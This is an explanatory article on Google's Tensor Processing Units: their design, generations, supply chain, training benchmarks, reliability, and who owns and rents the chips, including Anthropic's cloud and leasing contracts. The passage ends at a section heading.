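# Google's Tensor Processing Units as a source of frontier AI compute

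## What a TPU is and how the program grew

A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. It is an AI accelerator, a chip that is less general than an ordinary processor but faster at this kind of work. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Google has run TPUs in its data centers since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. It also rents and supplies them to other companies, including some that compete with it in AI. TPUs are one of the few alternatives to Nvidia's chips for training frontier models.

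### Why Google built a chip

Google's engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006 but kept deciding against it, because the few programs that could use it ran almost for free on spare capacity. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), that changed in 2013, when Google projected that it would have to double its data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks did the speech recognition. Google's slides for a 2017 conference talk, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give a higher figure for the same scenario, two to three times the whole fleet if only ordinary processors (CPUs) did the work. Both figures are projections, so the exact multiple matters less than Google's decision to act on it.

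Google feared the cost of inference. Training sets a network's parameters, or weights, from data. Inference runs the trained network to produce answers, and it happens every time somebody speaks to a phone. Google therefore bought GPUs for training and started an urgent project to build an inference chip, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of GPUs. The team designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. To save time, they put it on a card that fits a disk slot in an existing server, and they had the server send it instructions instead of making the chip fetch its own.

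Google began using its first TPUs in 2015 and announced them in May 2016. On six of Google's own applications, Jouppi and colleagues found the chip 15 to 30 times faster on average than an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU of the same period, with 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Those applications had strict limits on response time, which suited the TPU and left much of the GPU idle. The figures are a poor guide to performance in training, which the chip could not do.

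### How the chip multiplies

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. A CPU does this in many small steps, each time reading numbers from registers (small storage slots beside the arithmetic unit), operating on them and writing the result back. Reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic, so the TPU's designers chose a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers directly to their neighbors. The array is named after the heartbeat because data moves through it in waves.

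A grid of four cells can show the method. Suppose the inputs are a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights are a matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each cell holds the weight from the same position in the weight matrix. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each step. The top row receives 1 and then 3, and the bottom row receives 2 and then 4, starting one step later. Each cell multiplies the input it just received by its weight, adds any sum from the cell above, and passes the total down.

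| Step | Top left (holds 5) | Top right (holds 6) | Bottom left (holds 7) | Bottom right (holds 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 2×7 + 5 = 19 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 4×7 + 15 = 43 | 2×8 + 6 = 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 4×8 + 18 = 50 |

The totals that leave the bottom of the grid form the product, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The calculation needs eight multiplications. A processor that fetched both numbers for each multiplication would make 16 reads, and might also store and reread the partial sums. The grid makes eight reads, one for each input and each weight, and sends no partial sums to memory.

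The saving grows with the size of the grid, because multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications but involves only 2n² numbers, so each number the chip fetches is used in n multiplications. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells. In *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, Sato and Young (2017) calculate that these 65,536 cells, each doing one multiplication and one addition per clock tick at 700 million ticks a second, perform 92 trillion operations a second. The control logic took up about 2% of the chip, far less than in a CPU or GPU.

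The grid design has drawbacks. In the small example, half the available cell-steps are wasted while the grid fills and drains, though a real TPU avoids most of this waste by sending in each block of numbers right behind the last. Matrices smaller than the grid leave some cells idle. The design is also poor at general computation, so every group of TPUs still needs a host CPU.

### Memory, number formats and pods

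The first TPU could calculate much faster than its memory could deliver weights. Its ordinary memory chips supplied 34 gigabytes a second, which limited the speed of four of the six applications. From the second generation on, Google used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and the rate rose to 700 gigabytes a second.

*How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, uses a worked problem to show why memory bandwidth matters as much as arithmetic speed. A language model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes. Split across 32 fourth-generation chips, that is 12.5 gigabytes per chip, which each chip needs about 10 milliseconds to read. The chips have to read all the parameters at every step of generating text, so each step takes at least that long, however fast they do the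 arithmetic.

Arithmetic speed is measured in FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. The first TPU's 92 trillion operations per second were not FLOPs, because it worked in 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually good enough for inference. Training needs decimals, so for the second generation Google introduced bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that uses more of its bits for range than for precision. Google's engineers had found that range matters more to neural networks. Later chips added 8-bit and then 4-bit decimals (FP8 and FP4). Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so a peak speed means little unless the format is given.

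The second generation also had direct links between chips. These joined 256 TPUs into a pod, a set of chips on their own network that works as one supercomputer.

### The generations

The figures below for v2, v3, v4, v5p and Ironwood come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Those for v5e and Trillium come from Google Cloud's documentation, and those for the eighth generation come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

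| Generation | Year | Main purpose | Peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | Memory per chip | Largest pod, chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2015 | Inference | 92 (8-bit whole-number operations) | 8 GiB, not HBM | None |
| v2 | 2017 | Training | 46 (BF16) | 16 GiB | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | Training | 123 (BF16) | 32 GiB | 1,024 |
| v4 | 2021 | Training | 275 (BF16) | 32 GiB | 4,096 |
| v5e | 2023 | Training and inference at lower cost | 197 (BF16) | 16 GB | 256 |
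| v5p | 2023 | Training | 459 (BF16) | 96 GiB | 8,960 |
| Trillium (v6e) | 2024 | Training and inference | 918 (BF16) | 32 GB | 256 |
| Ironwood (v7) | 2025 | Training and inference | 2,307 (BF16); 4,614 (FP8) | 192 GiB | 9,216 |
| 8t | 2026 | Training | 12,600 (FP4) | 216 GB | 9,600 |
| 8i | 2026 | Inference and post-training | 10,100 (FP4) | 288 GB | 1,152, of which 1,024 active |

Google's headline comparisons often mix number formats. Jouppi and colleagues report that peak performance per chip rose about 100-fold from v2 to Ironwood, but that compares 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit; in BF16 the gain is about 50-fold, as they also note. Their 3,600-fold gain for a whole pod likewise falls to about 1,800-fold. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, announced that 8t has nearly three times Ironwood's compute per pod, but his figure of 121 exaflops for 8t is for 4-bit numbers, while Ironwood's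 42.5 is for 8-bit (an exaflop here is a million trillion FLOP/s). If 4-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's throughput, as Gupta and Mugazambi report, an 8t pod has roughly 1.4 times the peak of an Ironwood pod at 8-bit precision.

Two other details in the 2026 paper could mislead. The row for total pod memory is labeled in petabytes, but its numbers are in terabytes. A pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips holds about 1,770 terabytes, or 1.77 petabytes, the figure given in the paper's text. The paper also leaves Trillium out of the line of training machines, and a footnote describes it as focused on inference. The footnote is best read as a remark about emphasis, because Google Cloud's documentation presents Trillium as a system for training, fine-tuning and serving. Trillium's pods stop at 256 chips, so it fits poorly in a history of giant pods, but customers do buy it for training.

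The basic layout of TPU v2 has survived a change in AI methods, probably because the old and new networks both spend most of their time multiplying matrices. In 2016 the simplest kind of layered network made up 61% of Google's neural network work. By 2026 Transformers, the design behind today's language models, made up 74% of it. The paper that introduced Transformers appeared only after v2 was running. Skeptics had at first expected a chip this specialized to go out of date, since designing and deploying one takes two to three years and AI methods change faster than that.

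The demands of training and inference have diverged, which Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, gives as the reason Google made two chips in 2026. The 8t can do more arithmetic per second, while the 8i has more memory bandwidth, at 8,601 gigabytes a second. The 8t has 6,528, which is less than Ironwood has. Either chip can do both training and inference. The split has precedents, since Google had already sold v5e beside v5p and made an inference version of v4. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes two chips added in November 2026: the 8i Max, with double the compute and memory of the 8i, and the 8tx, for confidential inference.

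The Edge TPU, a small chip for low-power devices, and the Tensor processors in Google's Pixel phones are different products and are not used for training frontier models.

### Who makes a TPU

Google designs the TPU's architecture but owns no chip factory. Broadcom, an American chip company, has worked on the program since it began. It turns Google's specifications into a design that a factory can manufacture, contributes the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, and manages production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates and packages the chips.

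Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on April 6, describes two agreements. The first is a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of Google's TPUs, with no stated end date. The second covers networking and other components for Google's AI racks and runs "through up to 2031." News reports often describe Broadcom's contract as running to 2031, but that date applies only to the second agreement.

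Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* says Broadcom now shares the design work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* says Broadcom is working on 8t and MediaTek is leading on 8i. The first article gives TSMC's manufacturing process as 3-nanometer and the second as 2-nanometer, so the details deserve some caution.

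Marvell, a third designer and another American firm, expanded its role in August 2026. Evertiq's *Marvell and Google expand custom silicon partnership* (2026) reports that it will develop custom chips for several programs attached to the TPU. These include accelerators for inference, controllers for storage, networks and memory, and chips that compute close to memory, according to a Chinese business report, 界面's *Marvell与谷歌就开发定制半导体产品达成商业协议* (2026). As part of the deal, Marvell gave Google a warrant, a right to buy Marvell shares, for a stake worth about $12.18 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026). Google therefore stands to gain if its orders raise Marvell's share price.

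This gives Google more bargaining power over design than it had when Broadcom was its only partner, but it helps much less with manufacturing. TSMC also makes Nvidia's leading chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. An Ironwood chip needs eight stacks of this memory, while a v2 chip needed two. Google publishes how much memory each TPU carries but not who supplies it. A shortage at TSMC or among the memory makers would therefore affect both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so a lab that buys both has spread its risk less than it might seem.

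### From internal tool to product

For the first few years only Google used TPUs, in services such as Search, Translate, Photos and Street View. In February 2018 it began renting them to outsiders through its cloud business. It also runs the TPU Research Cloud, which gives accepted researchers free TPU time and expects them to share their results publicly.

Cloud customers do not always get the newest chips immediately. In April 2026 Vahdat promised that 8t and 8i would be generally available before the end of the year, but in mid-November Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed the whole eighth generation as "coming soon." Ironwood was the newest generally available TPU.

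The third stage is recent. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026), Vahdat reports that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities, and that Google now lets customers put TPUs in their own data centers. Google runs the TPUs it rents through its cloud and can monitor them, but it might neither own the TPUs in a customer's data center nor be able to see what they are doing.

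## What engineering papers and benchmarks show about training on TPUs

Most public evidence about training on TPUs comes from Google's own engineers. They publish detailed results, but they choose what to measure and which rival chips to compare against. Fewer results come from tests with common rules for all vendors, and the most detailed independent comparison with Nvidia's chips covers inference rather than training.

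### The 2017 comparison

The 2017 paper on the first TPU, by Jouppi and colleagues, tested the chip on six programs that represented 95% of the neural network inference in Google's data centers. There were two programs of each of three kinds: simple layered networks, recurrent networks (which work through a sequence step by step) and convolutional networks (common in image recognition). The six included AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind lab, and part of Google Translate. The paper compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both of which Google already had in its data centers.

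The TPU's speed advantage varied widely by program. On average, weighted by how much Google used each program, it was 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the CPU. Compared with the GPU, it was no faster on one recurrent network and 60 times as fast on one of the simple networks. The efficiency ratios of 30 to 80 exclude the host server's electricity use. With the host included, the TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the GPU server, and 17 to 34 times as much as the CPU server.

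One objection to the comparison is that the K80 was an old GPU by 2017. Nvidia's newer P40 could perform up to 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's peak of 92 trillion. Jouppi and colleagues replied that Google could not have bought a P40 in early 2015, and that giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would have tripled its speed. That is a fair defense of Google's decision to build the chip, but it would not have helped someone choosing between the TPU and the P40 in 2017. The CPU was also at a disadvantage because most of its programs used floating-point numbers. Converting one program to 8-bit integers made it about 3.5 times faster. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's efficiency lead over the CPU, excluding host power, would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

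### How a pod trains one model

Training repeats a cycle in which the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, the software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the gradient), and the chips adjust the weights. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian et al., 2023) describes three ways to spread this work over many chips.

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process a share of the batch. With four copies and 1,024 examples, each copy handles 256. The gradients are then averaged over the network, so all four copies receive the same weight update and stay identical. Model parallelism splits the large matrices inside a layer between chips. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. Large runs usually combine these methods.

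The number format helps too. BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision. The standard 16-bit format uses 5 and 10. BF16 can represent numbers up to about 3 × 10^38, while the standard format stops at 65,504. It can also represent numbers much closer to zero, which matters because the standard format would round many tiny gradients to zero. TPUs multiply in BF16 but add the products in 32 bits, so that rounding errors do not build up over long sums.

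Google's engineers now write most TPU programs in JAX, a Python library, and a compiler called XLA translates them into instructions for the chip. XLA merges successive operations so the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Pathways, another Google system, coordinates a single program across thousands of chips, even chips in different pods.

Many developers outside Google use PyTorch, a rival to the JAX library that began at Meta, and running it on TPUs used to involve an awkward translation into JAX. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes a replacement from Google and Meta that runs PyTorch on TPUs directly. This should make moving code from Nvidia's chips easier for a lab, though the lab would still have to retune the parts it had optimized for GPUs.

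### The optical network

Chips training the same model have to exchange data at every step, so a pod depends on its network as much as on its processors. TPU v4 uses a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which every chip has six neighbors and the last chip in each row connects back to the first. The building block is a cube of 64 chips (4 × 4 × 4) that fits in one rack, where electrical cables connect the chips.

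Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outgoing optical links, or 96 per cube. To close a row into a loop, the links at its two ends must connect to the same switch. The 96 links therefore form 48 pairs, and each pair goes to a different switch. Every switch has 128 working ports, two for each cube, so 48 switches can join 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips.

Optical circuit switches use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another, and they can change the connections in milliseconds. If a computer in one cube fails, the operator can redirect the mirrors to a spare cube without moving any cables. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, on a torus of the same shape. Technicians can repair the broken cube while training continues.

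A TPU v4 pod has 1,024 host CPUs. By a rough calculation, if each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all of them work at once only about 0.003% of the time. A single cube has 16 hosts and is fully working about 85% of the time, so around 54 of the 64 cubes should be usable at any moment. That is enough for three jobs of 1,024 chips, or 75% of the pod. Jouppi and colleagues give the same figure for jobs of this size. They also found that without the switches, hosts would have to work 99.9% of the time for large jobs to run reasonably well.

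The whole optical system accounts for less than 5% of the machine's cost and less than 3% of its power. It also let Google use each rack as soon as it was installed, whereas a TPU v3 pod could not be used until all 1,024 chips and every cable were installed. Users can also choose the shape of their network, and some programs ran 1.2 to 2.3 times faster after engineers adjusted the shape and the model's settings together.

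Few jobs need a whole pod. On one day in November 2022, 29% of the TPU v4 allocations that Google sampled had fewer than 64 chips, and only 8% had 2,048 or more. Ironwood's unusual pod size reflects this mix of job sizes. Its 9,216 chips form 144 cubes of 64 chips each, enough for four 2,048-chip jobs with 16 cubes left as spares.

### Google's training record

DeepMind used TPUs for AlphaGo. For its successor, AlphaZero, it generated practice games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs and trained the networks on second-generation ones. The fullest account of training a large language model on TPUs is *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, half in each of two pods. Each pod held a complete copy of the model and processed half of every batch, and the Pathways system managed the exchange of gradients between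 them.

PaLM's utilization was 46.2%, measured as the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that went into calculations the model strictly required. The chips also recalculated some intermediate results to save memory, and counting that work raises the figure to 57.8%. Jouppi and colleagues claim that TPU v4 can train a language model at about 60% of peak, but that figure is hard to compare with either number without knowing whether it includes the recalculation.

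Goodput measures the share of total time in which a job makes useful progress, after failures and restarts, while utilization covers only how well the job runs between interruptions. In their 2026 review, Jouppi and colleagues report a goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4, and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several 8,960-chip v5p pods in more than one data center. Some decline is to be expected because a larger machine has more parts that can fail.

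*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports hardware failures several times an hour. The training software dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the rest within tens of seconds, whereas earlier systems had waited ten minutes or more for replacements. The chips spent 93% of the time computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or were later discarded. Excluding those steps, goodput was closer to 89%.

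Nvidia's GPUs can also sustain long training runs. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, about one every three hours. Meta still reported more than 90% effective training time. Google's goodput is good evidence that TPUs can support very large runs but weak evidence that they do so better than GPUs.

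Google has disclosed less about its later models. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists TPUs as the training hardware and JAX and Pathways as the software, but omits the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilization. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much computing the training took.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong answer and keeps running, is harder to deal with than a chip failure that stops the job. In data-parallel training, the error can enter the averaged gradient and reach every copy of the model. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites Meta's finding that about one machine in 1,000 has the problem, and puts the expected rate in large training runs at one event every week or two.

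During Gemini 2.5's training, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the two attempts. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or roughly one in every 6,700 steps overall.

Ironwood has two built-in hardware checks. A self-test in the matrix unit runs known calculations during manufacturing, before the chip enters service, and periodically afterward. In the vector unit, which handles operations other than matrix multiplication, a replay circuit picks instructions at random and reruns them on different hardware during idle moments. Jouppi and colleagues report that the replay circuit does not slow the chip and has found faulty chips that every other test missed. They do not say how many, so it is hard to judge how much the circuit helps. It also does not cover the matrix unit, which does most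 of the arithmetic and relies on the periodic self-test.

### How long a very large run would take

These figures allow a rough estimate for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that regulators have used to mark out the largest models. Multiplying the number of chips in an Ironwood pod by each chip's BF16 peak gives:

9,216 × 2.307 × 10^15 ≈ 2.13 × 10^19 FLOP/s

At an assumed utilization of 40%, the pod delivers about 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s and would need about 136 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Four pods would need 34 days if linking them lost no efficiency. With a goodput of 93%, the times rise to about 146 and 37 days.

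The 40% utilization figure is somewhat cautious. PaLM exceeded it, as did a recent project to retrain Olmo 3 7B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had originally trained with PyTorch on GPUs. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports utilization of up to 57.4% on TPUs and quality that matched the original model's on data held back from training. At that rate, a single pod would finish the 10^26 run in about 95 days. But Olmo 3 7B is small, and many frontier models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text through only part of the network. These models can have lower utilization because the chips must exchange more data.

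A peak figure does not account for time spent waiting for memory or the network, software that does not suit the chip, failures, or the price of the machine and its electricity. Google's claim that performance per watt rose about 30-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood has the same weakness because it is based on peak speed divided by the power the chips are designed to handle, and neither number was measured on a real job.

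Google's carbon figures are closer to real use because they measure emissions from manufacturing and electricity per operation the chips actually perform. By this measure, Ironwood emits a little over a quarter as much as v5p. The 2026 review estimates how much carbon training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would emit on v5p. The run took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, and at 265 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10^18 operations, the total is 83 metric tons. The paper prints 83 million metric tons, apparently because of a mix-up between grams and tons. The 265-gram figure includes a credit for Google's purchases of carbon-free energy. Without that credit, the electricity alone would account for about 224 tons.

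### The AlphaChip dispute

In a 2021 Nature paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues presented a system that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to arrange the large components of a chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, and that Google had used it on a TPU. The comparison with human experts is hard to check because it depends on secret designs. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

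Outsiders could not see the TPU designs, so they tested the method on other designs. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt parts of the system that Google had not released. They found that commercial software and simulated annealing, an older technique, usually did better than Google's method. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) argued that the Nature paper lacked the data and comparisons to support its claims.

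Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the system on earlier designs, had given it much less computing power and had stopped its training too soon. The pre-training point is strong because the Nature paper had presented learning from earlier chips as a main advantage of the method. The critics answered that Google had reported, in its public code, comparable results on one test design without pre-training.

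Google has kept using AlphaChip for later TPUs, so its engineers presumably find it useful. It is still unclear whether AlphaChip beats the best commercial tools, and resolving that would require a test on modern designs that both sides can inspect.

### Tests under common rules

MLPerf Training is a set of benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that they measure how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. Companies choose which tests to enter, so a missing result could mean that a chip is slow or just that its maker did not bother to submit one.

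TPUs once did well in MLPerf's training rounds. AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019) reports three wins each for Google and Nvidia among the largest systems. In 2023 Jouppi and colleagues used MLPerf results to argue that TPU v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 in systems of similar size, while using less power. Both chips date from 2020, but Nvidia was already selling the A100's successor, the H100, when the paper appeared, so buyers could object, as in 2017, that the comparison left out Nvidia's newer chip.

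Google's entries then became sparse. MLCommons (2025) lists Trillium among the chips in the June 2025 round, but IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that Google entered it in only one test, for image generation. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Training v5.1 NVIDIA Dominates, while AMD Has a Strong Showing* describes AMD as the only real alternative to Nvidia in the next round. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* reports that nobody challenged Nvidia on the main language model tests in the June 2026 round.

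Google returned in November 2026 with ten results, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia GPUs that it rents out (Google, 2026). One Ironwood result was in a new reinforcement learning test, in which a model practices writing code. Eastmoney's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) reports that 640 Ironwood chips reached the target in 18.02 minutes, though it wrongly attributes all ten results to Ironwood. Nvidia finished the same test in 10.44 minutes with 1,024 of its newest GPUs, Vera Rubin (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia had the fastest time in all seven tests and was the only company whose chips appeared in every one.

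Multiplying chips by minutes gives about 11,500 for Ironwood and 10,700 for Vera Rubin, a gap of 8%. This comparison somewhat favors Ironwood, because larger systems tend to lose efficiency and Nvidia's was larger. Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* gave a similar warning about a chip-by-chip comparison of Trillium and Nvidia's Blackwell. Even so, the result suggests that Ironwood, a 2025 chip, is competitive on at least one modern training task. The test lasted only minutes, so it reveals little about how reliably a pod handles failures over months.

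The most detailed outside comparison, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), covers inference. It compares Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, which belong to the generation before Vera Rubin, running Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters. With all three chips using 8-bit numbers, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar.

Most of Ironwood's performance-per-dollar advantage over Nvidia's B200 came from price. 卜's *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%* reports that, when each user receives 20 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, each Ironwood chip produces 9,364 tokens a second in total, against 8,903 for the B200, a lead of 5%. The rest of the gap depends on the hourly price, so a discount from Nvidia could shrink it.

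Nvidia kept its lead in 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood does not support directly. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, also delivered about 30% more performance per dollar at mid-range response times, using a method of dividing the work that SemiAnalysis had not yet tested on Ironwood. The tests used single questions and answers, but *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that many TPU customers wanted results for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and account for a growing share of spending on inference.

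## Who owns and who uses TPU capacity

"Google's compute" can mean the chips Google designs, the chips it owns, or the chips its own models use. For TPUs, these three groups were once nearly the same, because Google kept the chips in its own data centers and ran its own programs on them. Today a company set up by banks can own TPUs that a competitor of Google uses to train its models.

### Estimates of ownership and use

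Google does not publish how many TPUs it has. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that converts each chip's computing power into a number of Nvidia H100 GPUs, or H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, within an estimated range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute.

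Epoch AI estimated the total volume of each type of chip, then divided the chips among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates, capital spending and its own study of large data centers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast in February 2026 that its capital spending that year would be $175 billion to $185 billion, about twice its 2025 total. That figure alone would be a poor guide to how many TPUs Google owns, because it also covers buildings, networks and Nvidia GPUs.

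A separate set of estimates covers the compute that AI developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns it. These figures, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), are for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
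| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Google DeepMind therefore used about a third of the computing capacity Google owned, though the share could be anywhere from a fifth to a half. The rest went to cloud customers and Google's other AI services. OpenAI owned very little hardware but probably used about as much capacity as DeepMind, so Google's owning the most chips did not give DeepMind a clear lead. Anthropic's total includes chips it rents from Google, so adding it to Google's 5 million would count those chips twice.

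OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its fleet's electrical power over time. It reported about 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. The estimate for DeepMind has a wide range because outsiders must guess how Google divides its chips. All these figures predate the growth of 2026, when Anthropic's spending on compute rose by about 77% in the third quarter alone.

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which leaves out memory, bandwidth and software. Trillium, Google's 2024 TPU, peaks at about 1,836 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 at about 1,979 trillion, so one Trillium counts as 0.93 of an H100. But Trillium has 32 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and about half the bandwidth, so the conversion understates how many Trillium chips a lab would need to serve a large language model. It works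 better for training, which depends more on arithmetic speed.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the largest publicly known outside user of TPUs. In October 2025 it announced that it would expand its use of Google's cloud to up to one million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. One million Ironwood chips would provide about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice what Anthropic used from all suppliers at the end of 2025.

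In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027, most of it in the United States. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reports that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, according to Broadcom's securities filing. That is nearly twice the power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. At the same computing power per watt, it would be about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, and newer chips should do better. According to Tom's Hardware, the 3.5 gigawatts are in addition to one gigawatt in 2026 and depend on Anthropic's commercial performance.

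The financial terms became public on October 26, when the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a stock market listing. It had amended the document three times by November 17. Three commitments involve Google or its chips:

| Commitment | Amount | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending with Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes it even if it uses less |
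| Lease of TPU systems from Broadcom | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | Five years | Signed; notes to Broadcom can cover up to $42 billion |
| More TPU capacity, from Google and other providers | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Committed, but the cost depends on price, delivery and deployment |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the Google Cloud figure from the November 2 amendment. It averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic had spent only $100 billion by the end of the contract, it would owe Google the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can leave the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem. By contrast, Anthropic's deals for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based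 capacity from SpaceXAI allow either side to cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

The three amounts in the table total between $371.5 billion and $396.5 billion. This sum is a poor measure of Anthropic's spending on TPUs, because not all of the Google Cloud minimum is tied to TPUs and the estimate for 2028 to 2031 could change. It is also a poor measure of Google's income, because part of the money goes to Broadcom and other providers.

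Other reported totals differ. The original October filing gave the Google minimum as $114.5 billion, and Anthropic raised it a week later. An earlier press report had put the commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) gives $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases instead of $125.2 billion. Interest might explain part of that difference.

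Totals for all suppliers vary even more. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, arrives at $542 billion to $567 billion from the October filing, which left the totals in its table of commitments blank. Sean reports $895.4 billion from the November amendment, without the estimate for 2028 to 2031. The later figure is the better one to use, and it puts the Google Cloud minimum at about 14% of what Anthropic has promised to spend.

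### Who pays for the leased chips

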